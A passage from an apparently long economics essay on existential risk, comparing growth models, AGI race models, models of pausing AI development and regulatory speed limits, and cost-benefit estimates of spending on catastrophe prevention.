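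If technology stops at its starting level (k = 0), protection still improves here, so cumulative risk is 1 and the chance of survival is 37 percent. The earlier result that stagnation makes catastrophe certain applies when safety stops improving too.

We can use the same formula to compare different kinds of acceleration. We calculated these figures from Trammell and Aschenbrenner's example, starting from k = 0.5.

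| Change | Cumulative risk | Chance of survival |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.00 | 13.5% |
| Everything moves twice as fast | 1.00 | 37% |
| Only dangerous technology moves twice as fast | 2.57 | 7.6% |
| Only protection moves twice as fast | 0.81 | 44% |
| Dangerous technology stops, protection continues | 1.00 | 37% |

Speeding everything up helps a lot, as the growth argument predicts, but speeding up only protection helps more, and speeding up only the dangerous part does harm. This is the case for Bostrom's idea of differential technological development. In a 2022 paper, Jonas Sandbrink and colleagues developed the idea into a principle for governments and funders. They would delay technologies that increase risk and favour three kinds that reduce it: safety features for a risky technology, defences against it, and safer substitutes for it. The paper's model case of a substitute is low-emission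 energy.

A measure is thus well targeted if it changes the order in which technologies arrive, so that protective ones come earlier relative to dangerous ones. A measure that delays both a vaccine and the pathogen it protects against by two years doesn't qualify, however strict it is. Funding, like regulation, can fail this test. Trammell and Aschenbrenner note that subsidizing risky technologies nobody would otherwise have invented doesn't necessarily lower cumulative risk.

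Some protections, such as treaties, court decisions and the training of inspectors, take years, and better laboratory equipment does little to speed them up. Others, such as vaccines and pathogen detection, come out of much the same research as the dangers they address, so a general slowdown delays them too. For AI, one reader of Aschenbrenner's 2019 draft cited AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky's argument that the work of building an unsafe general AI is easier to divide among many teams than the work of building a safe one, so extra growth speeds up the unsafe kind more. A participant who defended the model admitted that it doesn't cover such details, but suggested that safety depends more on the resources people devote to it than on the time available, so a poor and reckless world could waste the extra years.

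Trammell and Aschenbrenner answer their own counterexample in roughly the same way. If governments tighten safety policy as technology becomes more dangerous and people become richer, the policy doesn't follow a fixed schedule. Their answer therefore depends on how well governments do this.

### When wealth does not buy safety

In the growth model, one planner decides for the whole world and counts all the harm that a catastrophe would do. A real government counts mainly the harm to its own citizens, and it decides under pressure from rivals. Nuclear arsenals show the difference, since a world planner would have no reason to build any.

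Suppose that twenty equally large countries, instead of a single planner, share the danger in Trammell and Aschenbrenner's simulation, and that each ignores the harm it does to the other nineteen. The countries are as rich as the planner's world and value their own citizens' lives as highly. I roughly estimate from the simulation's equations that precautions would then begin about a century later, the hazard rate would peak at around 1.6 percent a year instead of below 0.2 percent, and the chance of survival would fall from 65 percent to 2 or 3 percent.

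Short political horizons do similar damage. The planner's discount rate, if constant, doesn't affect how fast the hazard rate falls in the long run, but it strongly affects the hazard rate's level. At the simulation's values, doubling the discount rate eventually raises the hazard rate by about 74 percent, and halving it lowers the hazard rate by about 43 percent. Doubling the level of technology, which takes 35 years of growth, lowers the hazard rate by only 13 percent. Trammell and Aschenbrenner find that a one-off gain in technology can do more for survival than an equal proportional gain in patience only if γ is above 2. At their central value of 1.5, making governments more patient would do more for survival than a comparable boost to technology.

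Neither failure makes slower progress safer. The twenty countries are worse protected at every level of technology, but they would still be better off spending less time at each level. A general slowdown can help only if policy fails in a way that depends on the pace of progress. Protection may improve at a rate that doesn't depend on technological progress, as in the counterexample, or people may give up safety to move faster, as in a race.

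*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models such a race between companies trying to be the first to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. Each firm divides limited resources between speed and safety. Speed improves its chance of winning, while safety makes the winner's AGI less likely to cause a catastrophe but delays AGI's arrival. When the same total resources are split among more firms, a larger share goes to speed and the resulting AGI is more dangerous.

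Once the number of firms passes a critical level, they keep racing even though each expects AGI to do it more harm than good. In an account by the University of Chicago's Harris School of Public Policy (2026), Dziuda explains that a catastrophe would hurt a firm whether or not it took part, so it may as well compete and hope to win. The account suggests this is why some AI executives ask for regulation while investing billions in the technology they warn about. Common rules would remove the pressure to cut safety to keep up.

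The result most relevant to the growth argument is about how wealth affects safety. In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model, richer societies always end up safer if γ is above 1. In the race model, Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that giving every firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but its effect on safety depends on the number of firms. More resources can make AGI safer when there are few firms, because each has enough for both speed and safety, but make it more dangerous once the number of firms passes a critical point. This result is theoretical, and nobody has yet determined the critical number for the AI industry.

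Some other race models give bleaker results. In *Competitively Irresponsible* (2025), several players decide how strictly to restrict a technology they will later use to compete with one another. Restrictions lower the chance of catastrophe but also make the technology less powerful. In every equilibrium in which players do not randomize, they all choose the same level of restriction, even when some fear catastrophe much more than others. The danger persists even if everyone values winning far less than survival. RAND, an American research organization, found that the incentives of states racing to AGI favour acceleration.

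Uncertainty about a rival can be enough to keep a firm from stopping. In *Racing to Ruin*, each of two firms would like to stop if the other did, but neither is sure that the other is rational. If both think a rational rival is unlikely enough, they race until disaster with probability one. At intermediate levels of trust, they may either stop immediately or race to disaster, and at high levels two rational firms are very unlikely to race forever. A measure that helps competitors verify each other's actions might therefore reduce the danger without slowing progress much.

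Trammell and Aschenbrenner accept that policy failure can overturn their result, but they think it would have to be "severe and lasting enough" to outweigh the benefit of getting rich sooner. A race to AGI could meet that standard in AI, but it is a poor argument for slowing technology in general. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues examine remedies for the race itself: fewer competitors, limits on resources, binding commitments to caution, or a careful public project. If one firm credibly promises to go slower, its rivals may slow down too. But limits on resources can backfire when only a few firms are racing, because firms with less to spend may have less for safety.

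### Objections to the model itself

Some critics have more fundamental doubts about the growth model, though several of their objections concern versions that Trammell and Aschenbrenner have since replaced. Thorstad's objections all concern the 2020 draft. One is that the draft modeled danger as coming from consumption rather than technology, which the later model addresses in form.

According to *Summary*, Thorstad also doubted that more work on safety would reduce the risks. Protecting the Earth from asteroids requires a way to deflect them, but people would probably use the same technology for mining and warfare, which could make an impact more likely. Trammell and Aschenbrenner's later model does not settle this doubt, because it prevents such cases from dominating by assuming that β is larger than α. The model also does not remove Thorstad's third objection, that real societies may not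 behave optimally, which Trammell and Aschenbrenner list as a caveat.

If Thorstad is right that no lasting period of safety lies ahead, the stakes on both sides of the trade-off shrink. Suppose the chance of extinction is 20 percent in every century, forever. Humanity would then survive four more centuries on average. A measure that halves this century's risk alone raises the average to four and a half. That is a large benefit, but small enough that ordinary gains in income and health can compete with it.

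Readers of the 2020 draft also objected to its fixed exponents. Safety technology might be weak now and powerful later, in which case someone who measured today's values would wrongly conclude that catastrophe was inevitable. A society might also shift its consumption towards less dangerous goods. In the later paper, Trammell and Aschenbrenner meet much of this criticism by extending their results to a wide class of hazard formulas, in which the exponents can vary and new technology can even lower the danger. They also drop the assumption that growth depends on an ever larger population. But every formula in the class must satisfy a strong condition, that a 1 percent cut in x lowers the hazard rate by at least as much as a 1 percent advance in technology raises it. This has to hold for technologies that nobody has invented yet, and I see no way to check it in advance. The model also still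 treats technology as a single sequence, so it cannot represent changes in the order in which inventions arrive, which mattered so much in the counterexample.

The long time scale remains in every revision. One reader of Aschenbrenner's 2019 draft asked why its graphs covered hundreds of years when people who worry about AI usually think in terms of 20 to 100. A defender of the model conceded that if AI arrived in the next 50 to 100 years, the long-run benefits of growth might never materialize. The strength of this objection depends on what sets the date at which AI determines humanity's fate. If that moment comes when technology reaches a certain level, faster progress still shortens the wait before it. If it comes at a fixed date, faster progress only means that the world faces it with more dangerous technology, and the safer centuries that were supposed to compensate may not follow.

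Post-growth economists reject the link between growth and safety. They want rich countries to pursue human wellbeing within environmental limits instead of a higher GDP. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues, 2026) argues that AI would be much more dangerous if developed in an economy devoted to endless growth. Companies would compete for profit at the expense of safety, and a superintelligent AI trained to pursue growth might treat people as resources for its own expansion. The paper proposes capping energy or computing power, putting the leading AI companies under public or not-for-profit ownership, and favoring AI tools over systems that act on their own.

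O'Neill and colleagues' best evidence against the growth argument is climate change. Societies already have the technology to stop burning fossil fuels. Renewable energy is now cheaper, they point out, yet vested interests and political obstacles keep fossil fuels in use. They add that people tend to use gains in efficiency to produce and consume more. So wealth and technology have not been enough to deal with the most familiar global danger. However, each country bears only part of the harm it causes to the climate, so the same evidence fits a growth model with bad policy. It shows that the planner is unrealistic, which Trammell and Aschenbrenner admit, but not that a poorer world would have done better.

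The claim that a post-growth economy would make AI safer has less support. O'Neill and colleagues base it on an argument about incentives, but they don't estimate how any of their policies would change the hazard rate, and they say it is too early to set out a full economics of AGI. Their proposals are closer to the growth argument than their rhetoric is. They want society to adopt technology selectively rather than stop innovating, and a cap on computing power would restrict only one field. In some versions of Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model, too, the planner's best trade-off between consumption and safety eventually ends consumption growth while technology keeps advancing. O'Neill and colleagues also support government control by quoting from a passage in which Aschenbrenner calls it insane to let a start-up develop superintelligence.

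## Models of what a delay can buy

In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's growth model, a year without technological progress only adds danger, because nobody becomes safer during it. People who want to delay a technology usually expect someone to use the time to find out how dangerous it is or to build protection against it. Several economists have modelled this, mostly with AI as their example, and their results depend heavily on what they assume happens during the delay.

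### Waiting to find out

*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) models an economy in which each sector can switch from an old technology to a new one. The new technology enables faster growth, but it may turn out to have very harmful uses. If it does, the harm begins at a random date, and some of the sectors already using the technology cannot switch back. For example, schools might be unable to stop using language models even if it became clear that students learned less with them.

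Each year that passes without a disaster makes it slightly less likely that one will ever come. Let μ be the probability that a disaster will ever come, and λ the yearly rate at which it would arrive if it is coming. Each year without a disaster multiplies the odds, μ/(1 − μ), by e^(−λ). If the odds start even and λ is 0.1, the probability of disaster falls from 50 percent to 27 percent after ten such years and to 12 percent after twenty. A planner who lets a few sectors adopt the new technology now and others later gets some of the benefit early, without exposing most sectors to the harm until the risk has fallen. In most cases, the best path is for adoption to start slowly and speed up only once a disaster has become unlikely.

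Acemoglu and Lensman also find, more surprisingly, that a technology which improves faster should often spread more slowly. In the simplest version of their model, a sector should switch if the damage it would suffer after a disaster, as a multiple of its output with the new technology, is below

L = 1 + (ρ − g) × [(1 − r)/(μλη) − r/(ρ − g₀)].

Here g and g₀ are the growth rates of the new and the old technology, ρ is the discount rate, r is the old technology's quality relative to the new one's, and η is the chance that a sector cannot switch back. This example uses made-up values of 5 percent for ρ, 1 percent for g₀, and one half for both r and η. When the probability of disaster is 50 percent, the threshold is about 1.2 if the new technology grows at 2 percent a year and about 1.1 if it grows at 4 percent. When the probability falls to 12 percent, the thresholds rise to 3.1 and 1.7. More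 sectors should then switch in both cases, but far fewer with the faster technology.

Faster growth in a technology's abilities can justify adopting it more slowly, for two reasons. Damage grows with those abilities, so faster growth makes an irreversible mistake worse. And if the benefits grow almost as fast as the planner discounts them, delaying them for a few years loses little of their total value. This holds only if damages rise in proportion to the technology's quality and at least cancel its benefits. Even then, faster growth can justify quicker adoption in the early years, because the new technology pulls ahead of the old one sooner.

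This is a good argument for caution about using a new technology, but it has little bearing on slowing research. In the model, the technology improves at the same rate whether or not anybody uses it, so slow adoption reduces consumption but does not slow the technology's development.

The disaster in the model is also survivable. People see the harm and switch back wherever they can, which is why keeping some sectors on the old technology helps. Nobody can switch back after an existential catastrophe, so waiting to see what happens would help against one only if smaller accidents or test results gave warning first.

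In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, firms that bear only part of the damage adopt the technology too quickly and sometimes in the wrong order, since a use that badly harms society can be very profitable. A uniform tax generally cannot correct this because harm differs between sectors. A regulator that cannot set a separate tax for each sector can still help by banning the technology in the most dangerous sectors until the risk has fallen far enough.

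### When only use reveals the harm

All of this assumes that society learns just as fast when few sectors use the technology as when many do. Acemoglu and Lensman defend the assumption by arguing that people can recognize many misuses before a technology is widespread. That seems right for some dangers, such as a language model's ability to help with cyberattacks, which testers can examine in advance, but wrong for side effects that show up only in large numbers of users or after years of use.

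*Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo 2026) classes the economist Joshua Gans's 2025 paper on AI adoption among the models in which society learns by doing. That assumption weakens the case for waiting, because delaying use also delays learning. Suppose a harmful side effect appears about once in every thousand firm-years of use. A thousand firms would discover it in about a year and ten firms in about a century, but under a ban no one would discover it. A regulator would therefore learn more from early use than from delay, and early use is fairly safe if firms can still withdraw the technology when the harm appears. Early use is a poor strategy if the first serious failure could be an existential catastrophe.

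In Koh and Sanguanmoo's model, a firm scales up a technology that may be good or bad for society, and it cannot scale it back down. Both the passage of time and the scaling itself produce information about the technology, and the firm may learn more than the regulator. The firm also bears less of the harm than society, or captures more of the gains, so it is more willing to take risks.

Their main result is that an adaptive speed limit gives the regulator the best worst-case guarantee. At each date, the regulator caps the technology's scale at the level it would choose if it ran the technology itself, and it adjusts the cap as it learns more. In the worst case, the firm knows nothing that the regulator doesn't, so no rule can do better than the regulator's own choice. If the firm does know more, it may stay below the cap. Because the firm is more willing to take risks than the regulator,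 anything that makes the firm hold back is also a good reason for society to hold back, so the outcome is at least as good as in the worst case.

A speed limit has another advantage over taxes and more complicated rules. Among rules with this guarantee, it is the only one the regulator would never later want to replace, provided the technology has a finite number of possible scales. The regulator therefore doesn't have to make promises it will be tempted to break.

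The theorem protects against a regulator's ignorance about the firm, but not against its mistaken beliefs about the technology. A regulator that overestimates the danger will set the limit too low. Koh and Sanguanmoo also do not say what speed is too fast, because the answer depends on the regulator's beliefs.

In an extension, they let a dangerous technology become safe over time, for example because researchers develop a vaccine or a legislature passes a law, and they assume that making it safe gets no easier as the technology grows. An adaptive speed limit is still the best rule. But the model takes as an input how much safety a month of delay adds, and that value remains unsettled.

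### A lab that divides its computing power

Gan's model centres on that input. In it, a frontier AI lab divides its computing power, or compute, among serving customers, research that makes its AI systems more capable, and safety research. The model covers what the AI Futures Project calls the takeoff period, which runs from an AI that fully automates software engineering to one that outperforms top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. At full speed, the period lasts 18 months, and the lab devotes half of its compute to capability research, 5 percent to safety research and the rest to customers. Compute doubles every six months.

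Safety research builds up a stock of knowledge, S, and the monthly hazard rate is

hazard = (state risk + transition risk) × e^(−S).

What the lab learns early therefore protects it against every later, stronger model. This assumption makes early delay valuable. A month of safety research at the usual level adds 0.086 to S, which lowers all later hazard by 8.3 percent.

Now let the lab stop improving its models for the first 12 months while it continues safety research at the usual level. Without the pause, cumulative risk over the takeoff period is 1.386, which is a 75 percent chance of catastrophe. With it:

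- Waiting adds 0.018. The first model is weak, so its state risk is only about 0.0024 a month, and it falls as knowledge grows.
- The risk after the pause falls from 1.386 to 1.386 × e^(−12 × 0.086) = 0.493.

The total is 0.511, or a 40 percent chance of catastrophe. This pause passes the break-even test by a wide margin, since it removes about 0.89 and adds 0.018. Three quarters of the danger at full speed comes in the last three months, when the models are strongest, so a year spent with the weakest model adds very little danger.

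Gan took both percentages from the AI Futures Project, which judged that full speed carries a 75 percent risk and that a safety-case regime would cut it to about 40 percent. Under such a regime, outside assessors estimate each company's risk and the government caps it. Gan then assumed that the regime would work like a 12-month pause, and solved for the productivity of safety research that would bring the risk down to 40 percent. He doesn't claim to have measured the resulting 8.3 percent a month, which he derived from the project's estimates and his own assumption.

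### Promising both safety and speed

The model can show how productive safety research must be before a government can make certain promises. Gan considers two. One is a ceiling on the hazard rate, which he sets at 0.049 a month for three leading companies together, or about 1.6 percent a month each. The other is a deadline, under which no milestone may arrive more than 12 months late.

Without any safety knowledge, the last model of the takeoff period would have a state risk of 2.82 a month, about 57 times the ceiling. The lab would have to halve that risk almost six times to reach the ceiling. If it put all its compute into safety research, each halving would take 2.9 months at the fitted productivity, so it would need at least 17.2 months. The deadline allows 30 months, 18 for normal development and 12 of delay. Therefore, if safety research is less than 0.57 (17.2/30) times as productive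 as the fitted value, no rule can meet both the ceiling and the deadline.

Gan also describes a plan that keeps both if productivity is at least 0.69 of the fitted value. The lab spends the first year entirely on safety research. By then its compute has quadrupled, so it can follow its original development path with 12.5 percent of its compute instead of 50 percent and put the rest into safety. At a productivity of 0.69, the chance of catastrophe falls to 8 percent. Between 0.57 and 0.69, it is unclear from the model whether another plan would work.

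Under this plan, customers receive nothing for 30 months and lose 13 percent of the value of the lab's services over five years. If the government can be sure that safety research is at least as productive as the fitted value, a much milder plan is enough. The lab then learns for 7.5 months and keeps serving customers with a reduced share of its compute during development. Customers lose 4.1 percent of five-year services, though still about half of the services in the first two years, and the plan also leaves an 8 percent risk. Evidence about how well safety research works would therefore be worth a lot even if it did nothing to improve the research.

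The minimum productivities do not depend on the 75 percent figure, because Gan scales the ceiling along with the danger. They do depend on whether early knowledge keeps its value. If half of it becomes useless as models grow stronger, the plan needs 1.07 times the fitted productivity instead of 0.69. How much customers lose depends on the length of the takeoff period. If it lasts 36 months instead of 18, they lose 43 percent of five-year services under the more demanding plan.

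### Which delays help

*How to pace the US frontier* (AI Futures Project, 2026) defines pacing as moderating when AIs above a given capability level are developed in a country or internationally. Gan lists the group's four options: a temporary pause with all compute serving customers; minimum shares for two uses of compute (for example, at least 70 percent for customers and 25 percent for safety research that the lab publishes); a nine-month lag on the models that labs use for their own research; and the cap on monthly risk. He adds two variants that direct compute to safety research, then compares all six under ten sets of assumptions, which differ on points such as how productive safety research is and whether its results carry over to stronger models. Every rule uses up a year of delay except the safety floor, which uses none.

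| Rule | Change in the chance of catastrophe, main scenario (points) | Range over ten sets of assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum shares for customers and safety research | −58.6 | −70.9 to −15.3 |
| Pause, with research compute moved to safety | −54.8 | −67.8 to −20.8 |
| Safety floor: compute moves from customers to safety, development continues | −29.1 | −43.7 to −7.4 |
| Pause, with all compute serving customers | −12.3 | −16.7 to −6.4 |
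| Ceiling on monthly risk | −10.5 | −73.7 to +24.5 |
| Lag on the models used for research | −6.8 | −36.0 to +12.1 |

A year of delay can be worth almost 60 points or fewer than 7, depending on when it comes and what the lab does with it. A risk ceiling can raise the total risk if safety research is weak, because it doesn't slow the lab until the models are already dangerous, and the lab then spends many extra months at a dangerous level. At half the fitted productivity, keeping to the ceiling takes 25 months of delay instead of 12.

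The safety floor deserves more attention than it usually gets in arguments about pausing. In the main scenario, it lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75 percent to about 46 percent without slowing development, so its only downside is lost services. It is the clearest case in these models of a measure that meets Trammell and Aschenbrenner's condition.

### How long a rival leaves

The 12-month deadline represents a rival country that keeps going. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, models that rival explicitly. It is six months behind and advances partly through its own research and partly by picking up what the leader has already worked out. When the leader stops, there is less and less left to pick up, so the rival slows down as it gets closer. If both would otherwise move at a steady pace,

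catch-up time = lead × (1 + u) × ln(1 + u) / u,

where u is the rival's progress from copying divided by its progress from its own research at the moment the leader stops. At u = 3.9, a lead of six months lasts for 12. The AI Futures Project supplied the lead and the catch-up time as judgments, and Gan worked backwards from them to the amount of copying. In his fuller calibration, copying accounts for 81 percent of the rival's initial progress.

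A one-sided pause can therefore last at most 12 months before the rival overtakes. The limit is 4.4 months against a rival that is also six months behind but has equal compute and copies nothing.

Within that limit, a one-sided pause can still greatly reduce the risk of catastrophe, but only on the strong assumption that the danger from both countries ends as soon as one of them completes the takeoff period. On that assumption, the chance that either country causes a catastrophe is 80 percent if both race at full speed, and 29 percent if the leader pauses for 12 months and moves its research compute to safety. If the rival's development stays dangerous until it finishes too, the pause only lowers the risk from 99 to 94 percent. The risk therefore depends far more on whether the winner can make everyone safe than on the exact length of the pause.

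Some domestic rules backfire when the leading country has a rival. The risk ceiling lowers the risk from the leader's own labs from 75 to 65 percent but raises the global risk from 80 to 97 percent. It slows the leader late in the takeoff period, which gives the rival time to draw close while both countries have very dangerous systems.

If both countries pause, neither loses ground, and a longer delay becomes possible. However, compute keeps growing during the pause, so the longer the agreement has lasted, the faster a country that secretly resumed development would catch up. The six-month rival needs 12 months to catch up if it resumes at the start, 8.6 months after a year and 5.7 months after two years, even though the visible gap between the countries has not changed. This leaves the other side less time to notice and respond, so both must pay for more monitoring as the pause continues.

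In Gan's example, the agreement stops being worth its monitoring costs after 18.9 months. Halving the cost of monitoring extends this to 31.8 months, and doubling it means the two countries never agree. I would ignore the exact durations, because Gan says the values he gives to survival and strategic control are not based on evidence. The mechanism is more convincing, and it also suggests that an agreement would last longer if it limited the growth of compute as well as the training of new models.

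### When a delay pays

Gan reduces the value of a short pause to one comparison. Let A be the cumulative risk still to come, m the fraction of it that a month of safety work removes, and w the monthly hazard rate while development stands still. The pause lowers total risk if

m × A > w.

At the start of Gan's scenario, the left side is 0.119 and the right side is 0.002. An immediate pause would still roughly break even if safety research were fifty times less productive than he assumes. The case for pausing weakens later because the current model is by then already dangerous and new knowledge has less future risk to reduce. From month 15.9 of the 18, a pause with safety research at its usual level does more harm than good.

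Starting a pause later can be better than starting immediately, because stronger models may make safety research more productive. Bostrom includes this possibility in his 2026 model of timing. Gan finds that if productivity triples over the takeoff period and half of the early knowledge becomes outdated, the best time to begin a 12-month pause is month 9.2. Waiting until then gains only about 3 percentage points over pausing immediately.

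If safety work achieves nothing, m is zero and each month of waiting adds w, which is the growth models' result for a standstill. Under both kinds of model, therefore, a delay is worthwhile when the safety it provides exceeds the exposure it adds. The models differ in their assumptions about m.

In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's simulation, the hazard rate today is 0.001 a year and the cumulative risk still to come is 0.43. A one-year standstill would therefore break even at an m of 0.001/0.43, or about 0.0023, which means that safety work during that year would have to lower all later hazard by about a quarter of one percent. Ordinary safety work would count if it continued during the standstill, because every later technology would then arrive after one more year of preparation.

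Whether safety work would continue depends on what the delay stops. A freeze on all research stops most safety work too, which leaves m close to zero. A pause in training stronger AI models lets safety researchers keep working, possibly with much more compute than before.

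## Estimates of what protection is worth in money

A delay slows progress, but many other protective measures, such as stockpiling medical equipment, cost only money. Economists estimate what these measures are worth using the value of a statistical life, which US agencies already use for road safety and pollution rules. The agencies infer this value mainly from wages. If workers want an extra $1,000 a year to accept a 1-in-10,000 greater chance of dying, 10,000 of them together receive $10 million for one expected death, which puts the value of a statistical life at $10 million.

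In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) applies the figure of $10 million a life to extinction. In his earlier "Russian roulette" model, he considered how much risk people should accept in return for faster growth. Here he assumes that companies will develop advanced AI anyway and asks what society should pay to make it safer. Avoiding a 1 percent risk of death is worth $100,000 a person, which is more than a year's GDP per person (about $85,000). Because the money would protect several decades of life, people could spread the cost over twenty years, paying at least 5 percent of GDP a year.

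Jones compares this with Covid-19, which killed about 0.3 percent of Americans. The United States lost nearly 4 percent of GDP as people cut back on economic activity, and many experts think the risk from AI over the next decade is at least as large as the risk from Covid-19 was. Jones admits that the comparison is loose, since the pandemic was short and nobody has shown that 4 percent was the right amount to give up. The 0.3 percent is also the death rate despite the precautions, so it doesn't show how many deaths the cutbacks prevented.

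### How well the spending works

What society should actually spend depends on how much risk the money removes. In Jones's model, people spend a share of GDP on safety for ten years, after which AI either kills everyone or does not. The remaining risk is

R × [1 − φ + φ × (1 − ξ)^G].

R is the risk without spending, and G is total spending, measured in years of GDP. The parameter φ (phi) is the share of the risk that spending could ever remove, and ξ (xi) is the fraction of that share that spending one year's GDP would remove. In the baseline, R is 1 percent and both parameters are one half, so spending one year's GDP lowers the risk from 1 percent to 0.75 percent.

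Jones finds that the best amount to spend is then 15.8 percent of GDP a year. His results table shows how this amount changes with φ and ξ. As a simple check, the last two columns below add what each person would pay over the ten years and what the removed risk is worth at $10 million a life.

| Assumption | Best spending, share of GDP a year | Remaining risk | Cost per person | Value of the risk removed |
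|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 15.8% | 0.67% | $134,000 | $33,000 |
| ξ = 0.1 | 0 | 1.00% | 0 | 0 |
| ξ = 0.2 | 7.2% | 0.93% | $61,000 | $7,000 |
| ξ = 0.8 | 12.5% | 0.57% | $106,000 | $43,000 |
| φ = 0.2 | 5.9% | 0.93% | $50,000 | $7,000 |

If spending is one-fifth as effective as in the baseline (ξ = 0.1), the best amount to spend is zero. The best amount also falls when spending is very effective, because less money is needed.

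Since nobody knows the right values, Jones ran 10 million simulations that drew R from 0 to 2 percent, φ from 0 to 1 and ξ from 0 to 0.99. He also varied the value of life and the number of years before the danger arrives. The best level of spending averaged 8.1 percent of GDP a year. It was at least 1 percent in 65 percent of the runs and zero in 33 percent. These results give no weight to future generations. When Jones counted one future generation as large as the present one, the average rose to 18.4 percent. The 65 percent figure depends on the ranges he chose, so it is not the probability that spending at least 1 percent of GDP is justified.

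The last two columns of the table show a more serious problem. Jones estimates that removing all of the removable risk in the baseline is worth 60 percent of one year's GDP. Yet spending 15.8 percent a year for ten years comes to 158 percent of a year's GDP, and it removes only two-thirds of that risk. The cause appears to be that his equation uses ten years of spending to calculate the effect on risk, but only one year of lost consumption to calculate the cost. If people bear the cost in all ten years, the first dollar spent in the baseline buys only about 40 cents' worth of safety, and the best amount to spend is zero. Spending becomes worthwhile only if a year's GDP would remove more than about 80 percent of the removable risk.

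This undermines the percentages in Jones's table and simulations, but not the first step of his argument, that even a small reduction in the risk of extinction is worth a great deal. In slides from August 2025, he calls it straightforward to justify spending a third of one percent of GDP, or about $100 billion. Spending $100 billion a year for ten years would break even if it lowered the chance of extinction by 0.03 percentage points, counting only the 330 million people in the United States and valuing each life at $10 million. If the initial risk is 1 percent, the money would have to remove about a thirtieth of it. Spending 1 percent of GDP, or more than $310 billion a year according to an article for Stanford's business school (Gilson 2026), would have to remove nearly a tenth. Whether either sum could do that depends on the available safety measures, not on the value of life.

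### A programme with a price

In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, a chapter of *Essays on Longtermism* (2025), Shulman and Thornley start from a list of measures and argue that ordinary cost-benefit analysis justifies far more protection than governments buy, even if it gives no weight to future generations. They consider global catastrophes, which they define as events that kill at least 5 billion people. This category is broader than existential catastrophe in the growth models, because it includes events after which the survivors might rebuild.

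Their programme for the United States would run for ten years:

| Measure | Cost over ten years |
|---|---|
| Pandemic preparedness, including prototype vaccines and better protective equipment | $176.4 billion |
| A national network that tests waterways and wastewater for unfamiliar pathogens | $122.4 billion |
| More staff and money for the Biological Weapons Convention | $0.8 billion |
| Measures against nuclear war, such as taking missiles off hair-trigger alert | up to $10 billion |
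| Research on AI safety and AI governance | up to $10 billion |

The programme would cost $319.6 billion in total, which Shulman and Thornley state as less than $400 billion. They assume that it lowers the chance of a global catastrophe during the decade by at least 0.1 percentage points. Such a catastrophe would kill at least five-ninths of the world's population, so each American's risk of death falls by at least 0.055 percentage points. Across 330 million people, that saves 181,500 lives on average. At $7 million a life, the lowest figure in the Department of Transportation's range, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion.

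They then assume that the government pays everything at the start and gets the whole benefit ten years later. Discounting at 7 percent a year reduces the benefit to $646 billion, which still exceeds the cost. About 80 percent of the benefit goes to Americans already alive. With assumptions that Shulman and Thornley consider more realistic (a risk reduction of 0.5 percentage points, a value of $11.8 million per life and a 3 percent discount rate), the benefit is more than twenty times the cost.

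The cautious version leaves less room for error. The programme must lower the risk by about 0.06 points to break even, so it would not be worth its cost if Shulman and Thornley had overestimated its effect by a factor of two. Even if the whole programme is worth its cost, some parts may not be. More than nine-tenths of the money goes to biological threats, although AI accounts for over half of the risk in the estimates Shulman and Thornley use. A smaller or poorer country would get much less for the same money. One with a fifth of the US population and a value of life a fifth as high would gain only about $26 billion under the cautious assumptions. Countries could solve this by sharing the cost, which Shulman and Thornley recommend for projects too expensive for the United States alone.

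The case for the pandemic measures is stronger than the rest because it doesn't rely on guesses about unprecedented events. Shulman and Thornley cite an estimate that Covid-19 cost the United States $16 trillion. If a pandemic that bad happens about once a century, the yearly risk is about 1 percent, and lowering it to 0.8 percent is worth $32 billion a year. The biological measures in their programme cost about $30 billion a year, so they would pay for themselves by preventing one in five such pandemics. Any protection against human extinction would be an additional benefit at no extra cost.

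### Counting future generations

Longtermists, who care especially about humanity's distant future, often argue that extinction would be overwhelmingly bad because it would prevent an enormous number of people from ever living. Shulman and Thornley reject this as a basis for government policy, partly because many citizens do not share the premise. Another problem is that if almost everything of value lies in the future, a government should demand extreme sacrifices from living people for a minuscule reduction in risk. It might build underground colonies whose residents never leave, and cut pensions and medical care to pay for them. It might also slow down any technology that carried even a very small existential risk, for instance by paying researchers large salaries to do something else. People could then miss out on cures for diseases.

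Shulman and Thornley argue that a democratic government could not keep such a policy, because it would lose the support of most citizens. They also think the policy would reduce existential risk only slightly more than an ordinary cost-benefit test would, since the most effective measures already pass that test. Longtermists could still try to persuade their fellow citizens to pay for things that mainly help the distant future, such as refuges from which survivors could rebuild civilization.

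Even people who give future generations equal weight may have good ways to help them besides preventing extinction. Alexandrie and Eden (2023), in *Is Existential Risk Mitigation Uniquely Cost-Effective?*, question the usual reason for putting extinction first, that humanity could recover from anything less. They divide the percentage of lives lost in the long run by the percentage lost at once. For extinction both are 100 percent, so the ratio is 1. If a war kills half of humanity and the population later recovers, the ratio is close to zero. But if the population stays forever at half of what it would have been, the ratio is again 1, and preventing the war can do as much for the future per dollar as preventing extinction.

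Whether the population recovers depends on how many children the survivors have. In a Malthusian model, natural resources limit the population, so survivors have more resources each and their numbers grow back. If social norms determine family size, the loss is permanent. A third model, by the economists Robert Barro and Gary Becker, treats having children as an economic choice. Wages rise after a disaster because labour is scarce, so parents can afford more children but also lose more income by caring for them. In Alexandrie and Eden's version, the population partly recovers from an initial loss below 13 percent, while a larger loss grows over time. If a disaster destroys people and capital in equal proportion, wages and family size stay the same, so the loss is again permanent.

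The same reasoning applies to saving lives. Alexandrie and Eden add $40,000 of new capital to the $5,000 that it costs, roughly, to save one life with malaria nets, so that the extra person doesn't make everyone else poorer. If humanity can expect 10^24 future lives, and the extra person makes the population larger by the same proportion forever, each $45,000 adds about 125 trillion lives. Per dollar, that is roughly 1,000 times an earlier estimate for protection against biological threats. The figure assumes that today's pattern of family decisions will hold for as long as humanity exists, and Alexandrie and Eden warn readers not to take it literally. They use it to show that events other than extinction can also have permanent effects.

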